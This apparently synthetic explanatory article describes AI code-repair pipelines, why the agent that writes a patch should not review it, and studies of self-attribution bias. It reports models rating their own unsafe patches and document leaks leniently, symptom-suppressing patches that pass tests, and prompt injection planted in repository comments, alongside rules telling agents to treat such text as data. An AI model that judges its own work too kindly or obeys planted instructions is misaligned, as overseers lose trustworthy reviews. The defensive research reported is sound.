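# Separating the AI that writes a code fix from the AI that reviews it

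## The stages of an automated repair pipeline and the roles in it

An automated repair pipeline is a chain of programs that looks for faults in software, writes corrections and checks them before anyone uses them. In the newest pipelines, most of these programs are AI agents. An agent here is a large language model connected to a program that lets it open files, run commands and read the results. The best-documented pipelines deal with vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit to read private data or take over a machine, but the same kind of pipeline can also repair ordinary bugs.

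Companies build these pipelines because AI models now find vulnerabilities much faster than people repair them. In the first months of 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and began privately reporting the vulnerabilities it found to the projects' maintainers. *Using LLMs to secure source code*, Anthropic's guide for security teams, states that by May 22, 2026 the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted the same figures to a security mailing list and added that the reports covered 281 projects. By November 2 Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported vulnerabilities in 680 projects, and 629 patches. The share with a known patch had doubled, from about 6 to about 12 per cent, while the number without one had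 roughly tripled.

These counts are uncertain. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, and Anthropic warns that they may include false positives. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total of reported findings fell between October and November because the company discovered that many were duplicates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by a vendor of vulnerability data, reports only 217 fixes. It counts the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, whereas the 629 is a total from the dashboard. By either count, most of the reported faults remain open.

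Slow writing of patches explains only part of the backlog. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the customary 90 days for a repair had barely begun, some fixes appear without a public notice, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also says in the report that business customers used one of its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the speed largely to these firms repairing their own code, with no volunteer maintainers or disclosure procedure in between. An agent that drafts fixes therefore spares maintainers the writing, but they must still judge whether each fix is good, and careless patches add to that work.

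### One finding from discovery to application

The order and number of stages differ somewhat from one pipeline to the next, but most designs contain the following.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Source code and notes on how the system works | Findings: reported faults, each with a location and a description |
| Verification | One finding and the code | The finding, confirmed or rejected |
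| Triage | Confirmed findings and knowledge of the deployed system | A shorter list, without duplicates, in order of urgency |
| Fix | One finding and the code | A patch |
| Review | The patch, the finding, the code and its tests | A verdict with reasons |
| Decision | One or more verdicts | Acceptance, rejection or a request for changes |
| Application | An accepted patch | Changed code |

Anthropic's guide combines the last four rows into one step, "patching", and adds two steps before discovery. The team first writes a threat model, a document stating which inputs the team trusts and what it counts as a vulnerability. It then builds a sandbox, an isolated environment where agents can run dangerous code without reaching real systems.

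*Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* (Yan, 2026), a conference talk by one of the guide's writers, follows a made-up fault through the whole pipeline. The program is a small order service that takes an order number from a caller and returns the order. To look up the order, the program pastes the caller's input into a database command written in SQL. A caller who sends a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change the command and read other customers' orders. The discovery agent reports this fault, called an SQL injection, along with the line where it occurs.

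A discovery agent should report even doubtful faults. Anthropic found that agents that had to search and verify in one step filtered their own findings and dropped real faults. A separate agent therefore verifies each report, starting by assuming the report is wrong. In Yan's example, this verifier receives the location of the suspected fault but not the first agent's reasoning. It sends the order service a manipulated request, and the service returns customers' personal data. The request is a proof of concept, meaning an input or script that triggers the fault and that anyone can run again later.

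Estimates of how many reports verification has to weed out vary widely. Outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 Anthropic findings they had reviewed by November, though that share includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from the same programme and had gone through 34. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low in severity. These reports are a small sample from one project, but they show what a recipient has to sort out when the sender's checks miss invalid reports.

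Triage is the stage that selects which findings are worth an engineer's time. It merges findings that share a root cause and ranks the rest by how easily an attacker could reach the fault and how much damage would follow. The agent in Yan's example rates the injection high on both counts. A person then lowers the likelihood because the service runs only inside the company, behind a firewall that blocks SQL injections. The fault stays in the code but moves down the queue. The verifier's attack had worked in a sandbox that contained the application, its database and a cache but no firewall, and it would have failed against the deployed system.

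At the next stage the fixer, the agent that writes the correction, produces a patch. A patch (or diff) is a text file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, and it changes nothing until someone applies it. For the order service its core would look like this:

```diff
-    query = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '{order_id}'"
-    cursor.execute(query)
+    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", (order_id,))
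```

The database now receives the command and the order number separately, and nothing a caller sends can alter the command. Anthropic's guide advises writing a test before the fix that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. This test joins the project's test suite, the small automated checks that run parts of the program and compare the results with what the developers expect.

The reviewer is an agent that judges a patch it did not write. It needs to run checks, such as the proof of concept and the test suite, and also read the diff. If the fixer had left the unsafe line alone and only made the service refuse any order number containing a quotation mark, the original attack might well stop working and every test might pass, but the cause would still be in place. Anthropic's guide lists fixing the symptom as one kind of failure, alongside patches that block legitimate input or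 cut off another service that depends on the code.

An adjudicator then turns the verdict into a decision, a role needed particularly when several reviewers disagree. The adjudicator can be another agent, a person, or a few lines of code that accept a patch only if every reviewer does. In Yan's sequence, a person must confirm the repair before it enters the main code, and Yan says he knows few companies that have fully automated the review of security patches.

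There is no technical need to give these roles to different agents. One model can find a fault, write a patch and judge it sound in a single conversation. This is self-approval, which means accepting a patch on the judgement of the agent or conversation that produced it.

Teams also divide the roles differently. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system in which the agent that searches for faults must deliver a proof of concept and a proposed patch with each finding. A validator, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding, and a later agent judges whether the fault matters in Cloudflare's live systems. A fixer then adapts the proposed patch to the project's style and runs the relevant test before and after applying it. The test must go from failing to passing, and a person reviews the result. Of 20,799 raw candidates, about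 12,057 survived validation. After Cloudflare added findings from another source and removed duplicates and misdirected or low-risk reports, 7,245 remained for its engineers. Cloudflare calls the fixer the newest and slowest part of the system.

### Two documented pipelines from Anthropic

Anthropic published the Defending Code Reference Harness in 2026 as the companion to its guide. A harness is the program that starts the agents, gives each one its material and collects the output. Anthropic released this harness as open-source example code for other teams to copy and adapt, and does not maintain it. One half consists of "skills", written instructions that a user calls up in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. As Anthropic describes them, the skills follow the stages closely. The first skill drafts the threat model from the code, its history and an interview with someone who knows the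 system. Another divides the code into areas and sends agents through them in parallel. The triage skill has several agents vote on each finding, then merges duplicates and ranks the rest. The patch skill writes one candidate diff per finding and gives each diff to an independent reviewer agent. The other half is a demonstration harness that runs unattended. It keeps the agents and the target program in isolated containers that can connect only to the model, and it builds the target from one fixed version of the code so that every agent works on the same version.

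The Claude Security plugin is a finished tool that runs inside a user's own Claude Code session. (Anthropic also sells a managed service called Claude Security, which monitors a company's repositories continuously.) The plugin scans either a whole codebase or a set of recent changes, and independent verifier agents examine each finding before it enters the report. The user then picks which findings to repair. According to Anthropic, one agent drafts each patch in a scratch copy of the repository, and a different agent runs the project's tests, if any exist, and reads the diff for problems it might introduce. The user receives the patch only if this reviewer can vouch that it addresses the finding, creates no new vulnerability and otherwise leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. If not, the user gets a short note explaining why. The reviewer can veto a patch, but the user decides whether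 to apply it, since the plugin never applies patches itself. This is all Anthropic's account of how the tool should behave, not a measurement of how often its reviewer is right.

### The rule among people, and where the comparison fails

Organisations separated certain duties long before AI agents existed. In a well-run accounts department, the person who approves a payment does not also record it in the books, so a theft needs two people to cooperate. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computing in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They compared it to a lock with two keys held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or breach of trust can open it. Separation of duties is also control AC-5 in Special Publication 800-53, the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which requires an organisation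 to identify the duties that different individuals should hold and set access rights to match. Programmers apply the same idea in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it joins the shared code.

Among people, the rule deters dishonesty, because a cheat needs an accomplice who has something to lose. It also catches honest mistakes, because the second person knows different things and hasn't spent hours working toward the first person's answer. Deterrence hardly carries over to a pipeline in which one model both writes and reviews the fix. Two calls to the same model have no separate careers or liabilities, and they can agree on a wrong answer without collusion, since the same trained network produces both outputs.

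The second job carries over in part. Cloudflare warns that a single model tends to look at code the same way every time, so it runs discovery on one model and the later judgement and fixing on another. In its experience, different models each find a different share of the bugs in the same code, which supports the choice. Cloudflare also calls the second model an unbiased third party, but that does not follow, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public code and may well share blind spots.

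A pipeline can fully copy the human rule's division of access and information. A reviewer without permission to edit the code cannot quietly alter the patch, whatever model it runs on. A reviewer in a fresh context, a new model call that includes none of the conversation in which the fixer wrote the patch, has not read the fixer's arguments for it. A model that reviews a patch in the same conversation where it wrote it has neither safeguard, and it may also be biased towards its own work.

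## Why a model judges its own fix too kindly

When someone asks a coding agent, in the same conversation, whether the patch it just wrote is correct, the patch appears as the agent's own earlier reply. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this alone changes the verdict. Language models rated code patches and other actions, sometimes in a new conversation and sometimes as the model's own earlier output. The models tended to rate identical work higher when it appeared as their own output, a difference the paper calls self-attribution bias.

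### How the experiment worked

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, in which markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The user's turns hold requests and material, and the assistant's turns hold the model's replies. An experimenter can therefore move a patch from one kind of turn to the other without altering a character of it. Khullar and colleagues compared these conditions:

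| Condition | Where the patch stands | Counterpart in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In the user's turn of a new conversation, normally with no author named | A reviewer in a fresh context |
| Previous turn | In an earlier assistant turn, after which the user asks for a rating | A developer asks the agent to check what it has just written |
| Same turn | In the same reply as the rating | An agent that writes a patch and adds a score to it |

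The main experiment used SWE-bench, a public collection of real bugs from open-source projects. A model received a description of a bug and the relevant files, and wrote a patch in one attempt. It then rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, and the project's tests showed whether it worked. The researchers picked bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that the sample would contain plausible but wrong patches.

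Other tests covered code security and the risk of actions on a computer, such as answering a suspicious email or forwarding a confidential document. Khullar and colleagues mention ten models but list eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic; Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google; and GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI. All date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released several newer generations.

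### What happened to the ratings

To measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones, the researchers used a statistic called AUROC. Suppose someone draws one working patch and one failing patch at random. AUROC is the chance that the working patch has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(working patch rated higher) + ½ × P(equal ratings)

An AUROC of 1 means that the ratings always put the working patch first, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC was 0.99 at baseline, where the model rated the patch in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier reply and to 0.89 when the model rated it in the same turn. If ties count as half a mistake, the ratings got about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in 100 wrong, respectively. These figures seem to describe one model, probably GPT-5, rather than an average over all the models.

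AUROC dropped because ratings rose most for incorrect patches, which changed the order of the patches. Adding one point to every rating would have left the order, and so AUROC, unchanged. Correct patches may have risen less partly because their ratings were already high, but the effect on a pipeline is the same. If a pipeline accepts every patch rated 7 or higher, an incorrect patch that would get a 5 in a new conversation passes when it gets a 7 in the original one. Raising the threshold to 8 would reject that patch, but also any correct patch that the model had rated 7.

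In the security test, the researchers planted misleading text in the code and kept only the cases where the model had followed it, so every patch was unsafe. In one of these settings, the model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the patch appeared as its own work. The ratio doesn't show how often the model approved unsafe patches, but it matters because a pipeline uses a reviewer to make this very decision.

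Risk ratings of computer actions sometimes swung from one end of the scale to the other. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of some leaks of confidential documents at 9 or 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Such drops were uncommon, and comparable increases were five to ten times rarer.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the security of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias weakened in some cases with long reasoning, which they attribute to the conversation looking less like something the model would have produced itself.

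Telling the model that it had written the patch also had little effect. In this test, the patch stayed in the user's turn and only the sentence about its author changed, naming the model itself, another model or no author. A given model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other. So the bias depends mainly on where the patch appears in the conversation, and a reviewer in a fresh context can learn who wrote the patch without much harm. The test does not show whether a developer who stays in the old conversation could cancel the bias by telling the model that a stranger wrote the patch.

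### Why tests on stored patches miss the bias

Teams usually test a reviewer by having it rate patches with known outcomes. Researchers call the test off-policy when another model or a person wrote the patches, and on-policy when the reviewing model wrote them itself.

Khullar and colleagues found bias in code correctness ratings almost only on-policy, when the model rated patches it had written itself. When it rated patches it had not written, AUROC stayed at 0.99, even with the patch in the assistant's turn. A team that relied on this result would expect an AUROC of 0.99 from its reviewer but get 0.92 or 0.89 when the agent reviewed its own patches. An approval threshold chosen on patches the agent had not written would then let through more bad patches than the team planned for.

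The researchers also had each model rate every other model's patches in both formats. Ratings improved most when the writer and rater were the same model. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the follow-up question is just a friendlier prompt, because that should raise the ratings of everyone's patches. The pattern is less consistent outside code. Ratings of the computer-use scenarios shifted even though the scenarios were fixed in advance. On a set of fixed essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of ten models in the researchers' ranking became stricter when the work was presented as their own, although the researchers describe lenient shifts as more common in their text.

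A later study of design documents shows how easily a test can miss the effect. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted defects in 47 software designs and gave them to fresh reviewers. Some reviewers also received a conversation in which the design had supposedly taken shape, presented as their own earlier exchange. Those reviewers found 87.5 per cent of the defects visible in the document, against 88.4 per cent for reviewers with the document alone. These similar results don't rule out self-attribution bias, because no reviewer was judging its own work. The designs came from public repositories, and a separate session had scripted both sides of each conversation.

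Nobody has yet explained why the model's own text should matter so much. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. An instruction-trained model was more certain of its next words, as measured by entropy, after text it had generated itself and, separately, after text in the assistant's turn. The same model before that training showed neither effect. Both conditions apply when an agent reviews its own patch in the conversation where it wrote it, but the link between greater certainty about the next word and leniency is a hypothesis. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) describes a related tendency in research agents, which stick to a course of action more firmly when the record presents the earlier steps as their own.

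Developers have a reason to use the weaker format. A follow-up question takes one line to write, and it costs less because the service running the model can reuse its earlier computation on the conversation. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the material into a new context instead. Teams that keep the follow-up question should at least test it on patches the same model has just written.

### Self-preference and the self-correction blind spot

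Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, a model's tendency to choose its own output over other models' outputs. Self-preference matters in a repair pipeline when a model compares several candidate patches, including one it wrote. Self-attribution bias can occur with a single patch, because the model judges the same patch more favorably when it is attributed to the model than when it is attributed to someone else.

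Earlier research had already examined self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text. In a 2024 study that Khullar and colleagues review, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri traced the preference to familiarity, since a model's own text is made of words to which it assigns high probability. Many measurements of self-preference are hard to interpret because a strong model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measured the preference against the verdicts of three outside models.

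With stricter controls, much of the effect disappears. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having each of ten models pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten then scored the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven models gave higher average scores to their own selections, but no general preference remained after the researchers accounted for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. These models were newer than those in the March experiment and included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

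Chae and colleagues' results on labels are closer to those of Khullar and colleagues than the two papers' seemingly opposite summaries suggest. Chae and colleagues found that the words "your own selection" raised scores and that attributing the selection to another language model lowered them, whoever had really made it. All ten judges showed the difference, which was about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 7 per cent of the range. Khullar and colleagues treated a half-point spread as minor, though it was 5 per cent of their range. Story ideas also have no test suite, and a judge with little evidence may rely more on a label than one that can trace an error through code.

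Labels have had small effects on some other recent models too. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic told Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and measured how much their ratings changed. Ratings from Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than 0.2 points out of ten, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The test did not measure the effect of the text's position in the conversation, which mattered far more than the label in the March experiment.

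The self-correction blind spot concerns whether a model repairs an error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong answer or faulty reasoning step either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. He defined the blind spot as

1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's turn ÷ share corrected in the user's turn)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when errors appear in its own reply instead of a user's message. A model that corrected 80 of 100 errors when a user made them, but only 20 when the same errors appeared in its own reply, would have a blind spot of 75 per cent. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent, so the models could evidently correct many of the errors they left uncorrected in their own replies.

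Tsui traces this to training examples, which rarely show anyone noticing a mistake halfway through an answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. Longer reasoning failed to help in the March experiment, but the tasks differ. Tsui's models had to interrupt themselves without being asked, and "Wait" prompted them to do so. In the previous-turn condition, a user had already asked for a judgement, and the model's answer was too favourable. The results also differ on whose errors matter, since Tsui's blind spot appeared with planted errors that the model had not made. Part of the gap may arise because a wrong answer in a user's message invites correction, while a finished reply does not.

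### Whether a new call is already an independent reviewer

A language model keeps no memory between calls. It receives only the text in the current request, so the program around it resends the conversation each time. One might object that no special arrangement is necessary, because a new conversation contains no record of the patch and so already provides an independent reviewer.

The baseline result supports much of this objection. The model that wrote the patches reached an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated them in a new conversation. The other conditions used the same model and differed only in the surrounding text. A pipeline can therefore avoid self-attribution bias without a second model if it leaves out the earlier conversation. A coding tool that resends the history with every request brings the bias back, even though the model keeps no memory between requests.

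No published study seems to have repeated the March experiment on later models, and the closest tests give mixed results. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews were scored with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are right. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6 per cent and a single review in the original session scored 27.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Only a second review in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7 per cent. Song had claimed more in the paper's first version, but narrowed the claim after finding that it rested on one of three runs. The test is still limited because it used planted errors rather than mistakes the model had made by accident, and because the fresh sessions answered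 in English while the others answered in Korean.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models their own drafts to review in a separate call, with no record of how they were written. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program. On 116 programming problems, GPT-5.5 improved from 83 correct solutions to 98. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 106 because its review repaired three programs and broke three others, which shows that a fresh context does not guarantee a gain. The study did not test review in the original conversation, so it cannot show how much the fresh context contributed.

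However, leaving out the old text doesn't remove the blind spots that two calls to the same model share. Any fault that reaches the reviewer is one the model already failed to catch when it wrote the patch, so a second call is likely to miss it too.

*PROBE* (2026) provides some evidence of such habits. In this study, coding agents searched whole repositories for bugs, and separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found many of the same ones. Within a given type of bug, the runs overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the bugs that maintainers had fixed. Maintainers have their own reasons for choosing what to fix, so the ratio exaggerates how unusual the model's view is. Still, the overlap suggests that a new call to the same model does not provide an independent view.

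Tsui's study also supports this. Besides planting errors, he collected mistakes in mathematics and factual answers that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When he presented these mistakes as someone else's, the model that had made them caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent. Changing the attribution therefore helped only a little, at least for these errors, though some of the missed mistakes may have been beyond the models' knowledge.

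The hard part of checking code is often thinking of the failure at all. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 real code changes that each introduced a defect, which a later change repaired. One of them altered how the testing tool Pytest recognises a Python environment. It passed human review, but 23 days later users reported that it failed for environments built with another common tool. Eleven models received the original tasks without any hint of the later defect. On average they completed 60.7 per cent of the tasks, but only 14.8 per cent without the defect. When Patel and colleagues described the defect, the models resolved 91.2 per cent. Widely used instructions for code review did not raise the 14.8 per cent. The study did not test a separate reviewer on the finished patch, but it suggests that a reviewer running on the same model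 would also struggle to think of the failure.

Separate reviewers also struggle to judge code correctly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested code-review agents. They opened the faulty file in 95.6 per cent of runs and reported some problem in it in 80.2 per cent, but identified the actual bug in 56.2 per cent. In most of the other runs, they looked at the right code and misjudged it. Some failures occurred because the agents believed a comment or description of what the code was supposed to do, which is one reason to consider withholding the fixer's explanation from the reviewer.

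In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether finished implementations were correct, without revealing who had written them. The verdicts were right only 53 per cent of the time. The March experiment's AUROC of 0.99 measures a different ability, which is how well a reviewer ranks working patches above failing ones. It does not depend on the score at which a patch is accepted. A reviewer that gives every failing patch an 8 and every working patch a 9 has a perfect AUROC, but with a threshold of 7 it accepts them all. The March experiment also used SWE-bench, which has been public since 2023, so the models may have seen some of the real fixes in training, whereas Cuadron and Gupta checked the code against hidden tests from 140 projects. The 0.99 is therefore good evidence that a fresh context removes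 a bias, but it only weakly supports the claim that the reviewer will be right about an unfamiliar patch.

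## What the reviewer is told and what is kept from it

A fresh context removes the conversation in which the fixer wrote the patch, but a developer still has to decide what to include in the new call. Pasting in the fixer's explanation would expose the reviewer to the fixer's arguments again, though it would not bring back self-attribution bias, which depends mainly on where the patch appears in the conversation.

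Anthropic's *patch* skill, part of the reference harness, restricts the reviewer's input more than most designs. Its published text includes the exact prompts for both agents. When the findings come from the harness's automated runs and include inputs that crash the program, the skill hands the work to another program that builds and attacks the patched code. Otherwise it works in static mode, where the agents may read code but not build or run it, so the reviewer's judgement is the only check before a person reads the diff.

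### What each agent receives

In static mode, the session running the skill starts one fixer for each finding and later one reviewer for each diff.

| Material | Fixer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| File, line and fault category | Receives it | Receives it |
| Unpatched source code | Can read it | Can read it |
| Title and severity | Receives them | Does not see them |
| Description of the fault | Receives it | Does not see it |
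| Recommended repair | Receives it, if there is one | Does not see it |
| Diff | Writes it | Receives it |
| Rationale and notes on the patch | Writes them | Does not see them |

The fixer gets the full finding so it knows what to repair, but it is also told to read the code and not rely on the description alone. It must trace the bad value back to its origin, search for the same mistake elsewhere and keep the change small. It then rereads its diff as an attacker would and names an input that might bypass the fix. The fixer's notes cover the similar places it checked, the attack it considered and the test it added. They go into the results for the person who will apply the patch, but the reviewer never sees them.

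The reviewer reads the unpatched source and works out for itself what is wrong near the reported line before it judges the diff. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a reader can often comment on naming or readability from the diff alone, but must understand the whole change and how the program behaves to find functional defects.

This separation depends on an easily overlooked setting. The session that runs the skill has read every finding, and an agent that starts as a fork, or copy, of that session inherits everything in it. Anthropic therefore requires the session to name an agent type each time it starts an agent, which prevents a fork. If a developer adapting the skill dropped this setting, the reviewer would have all the descriptions in its context, but its prompt would still state it had not seen them.

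### The four questions and the rule for acceptance

The reviewer first checks whether the diff touches only code on the path between the reported line and its callers, and lists any changes outside that path. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* notes that unrelated changes create noise in which reviewers can miss a critical change.

The second question is whether the diff repairs a root cause or suppresses a symptom. The prompt's examples of suppression include catching an error and ignoring it, returning early for one particular value, and deleting the check that reported the problem.

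Next, the reviewer looks for new attack surface, meaning new ways for an attacker to influence the program. A patch can create these by parsing more input, trusting a new input field, weakening validation elsewhere or removing a security check.

For the last question, the reviewer scores the patch's style from 0 to 10, based on whether a maintainer would merge the diff as it stands. Scores up to 3 are for suppression or a repair in the wrong part of the program, 4 to 6 for a correct but untidy patch, and 7 to 10 for a small, targeted one. The reviewer must reject a patch unless it stays in scope, fixes a root cause, adds no attack surface and scores at least 5 for style. When it rejects a patch, it must give its reasons, citing specific parts of the diff and the source.

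Suppose a shop's website lets customers download attachments by file name. A scanner reports a path traversal, a fault that lets a caller use a name beginning with `../` to leave the attachments folder and read other files on the server. The fixer proposes this patch:

```diff
 def read_attachment(name):
+    if name.startswith("../"):
+        return b""
     path = os.path.join(UPLOAD_DIR, name)
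     with open(path, "rb") as f:
         return f.read()
```

The patch blocks the reported attack, but a caller can still put the `../` later in the name, or give an absolute path, which makes `os.path.join` ignore the attachments folder. The patch passes the scope and attack-surface questions because the diff stays within the faulty function and adds no attack surface. It fails the suppression question because it returns early for one form of bad input and leaves the unsafe lines unchanged. A real repair would work out the complete path and refuse any file outside the folder. The patch also can't score more than 3 on the style scale, however neat it looks, because that is the limit for suppression.

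The questions don't directly cover whether legitimate requests still work, although a reviewer might consider this when deciding if it would merge the patch. Anthropic's test in its Claude Security plugin is broader because the reviewer must also vouch that the program's other behaviour stays the same.

The scope question also conflicts with the fixer's instructions. The fixer must repair the same mistake wherever else it occurs and add a test if the project has a place for one, and both changes can fall outside the path from the reported line to its callers. A reviewer that applied the rule literally would reject a patch for including such changes, and it cannot read the note in which the fixer explains them. Teams that copy the prompt could add an exception for tests and for repairs of the same mistake elsewhere.

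### Why the reviewer does not see the explanation

One reason to withhold the explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. Someone who first reads that a patch "now validates all input" may check whether the new code looks like validation without asking which inputs it misses. In its guide, Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping the discovery agent's reasoning from the agent that verifies findings, which is that the verifier might simply agree with it. That verifier may still receive the written finding, so the patch reviewer gets less information than the verifier does.

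*Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment with four models on 250 pairs of vulnerable and patched files. Telling the models that the code was free of bugs cut their detection of vulnerable files by 16 to 93 percentage points. These older models also flagged most of the patched files when given no such hint, so part of the drop reflects fewer files being flagged overall, not only missed vulnerabilities.

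Less direct statements can also sway a model. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had models choose between a correct and an incorrect piece of code, then added a short note about each without changing the code. One note called one candidate a refined revision and the other the original draft. Another credited one candidate with detailed step-by-step reasoning. The judges were often more accurate when the notes favoured the correct code, and much less accurate when the notes favoured the incorrect code. The largest shift for the GPT-based judge came when it compared unit tests. Its accuracy fell from 77.5 to 62.5 per cent when a note praised one candidate's formatting and "engaging trivia".

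Neither experiment used real explanations from a fixer, and two of the three judges that Zhao and colleagues tested had only three or four billion parameters. The results therefore show that a sentence beside the code can change a verdict, but not how much a fixer's rationale would sway a current reviewer.

Human reviewers usually want the author's explanation. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes review as trying to reconstruct a colleague's intent, often by asking them. It points out that a model's stated reasoning may be confabulated, meaning plausible but not the real basis for the code. The explanation might then describe a sound fix that the diff does not make, and a reviewer that trusted it would judge the described fix instead of the actual change.

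### Text planted in the repository

The other reason for withholding the explanation is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it should treat only as data. Any contributor to a repository could plant an instruction for AI agents in a comment, documentation or an error message, and a scanner may copy it into the description of a finding. The fixer has to read that description. If the reviewer read it too, the same instruction could influence both agents.

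Withholding the description closes the most convenient route for an attacker, because the scanner would otherwise deliver injected text directly into the reviewer's prompt. But the reviewer can still read planted comments in the source files it opens, and the diff contains unchanged lines from around the edit and any comments the fixer added. Anthropic's conclusion in the skill's design notes that injected text "cannot pass its own gate" is therefore too strong.

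The Claude Security plugin labels repository text in its prompts. Oleksii Nikiforov, an engineer who analysed the prompts on his blog nikiforovall, found that the plugin encloses all such text between named markers, with different names for, say, findings and the threat model. Each of these prompts ends with the same reminder that the marked text is evidence to check, not instructions. The reminder has to be repeated because an agent in a fresh context has not seen the earlier prompts, and even one unmarked passage could be mistaken for instructions. The plugin also words field names cautiously, so a verifier reads "severity as reported" instead of "severity", which presents the rating as someone's claim.

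Labelling text is weaker than withholding it, because a label works only if the model follows it, while text the model never receives can't influence it. But the reviewer has to read code to judge it, so its input must always include some repository text. A sensible design withholds whatever the reviewer doesn't need and labels the rest.

### When the reviewer does not know the intent

A reviewer with so little information may accept a tidy fix to the wrong problem. Suppose the shop's download function doesn't check who is asking. The scanner files a finding in the category "access control", with a description of how customers can read each other's attachments by changing the number in a request. The fixer misunderstands and adds a check that the caller is logged in.

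The reviewer is given only the line, the category and the diff. It opens the function, finds that anyone can call it without logging in, and finds that the patch fixes this. The change is small, in the right place and aimed at a real root cause, so it passes all four questions. But customers can still read each other's attachments, and the withheld description would have exposed that mistake.

A more precise category would help the reviewer without adding any prose, and the skill can take one from the finding's entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software faults. The fault in this example is CWE-639, in which a user can reach another user's data by changing a key. A reviewer given that entry would know that a login check is not enough.

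Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, offers some evidence on how much the missing intent matters. Three models reviewed code, tutorials and presentation scripts with planted errors, either with or without the original request for the work. The scores are F1, in per cent:

| Reviewer | With the request | Without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 | −0.2 |
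| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 | 29.0 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | 27.0 | +3.0 |

Withholding the request did no visible harm, but Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. The experiment also had no patches that solved the wrong problem. Its planted errors were mostly ones a careful reader could notice in the work itself, such as factual mistakes and contradictions, so the experiment provides little evidence about the failure in the shop example.

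Song's paper also qualifies his earlier comparison of reviews in a fresh session with reviews in the original one. The fresh reviewers had not seen the request, but those in the original session had, so the two groups differed in what they knew about the task as well as in whether they could see the conversation.

### An independent specification or test

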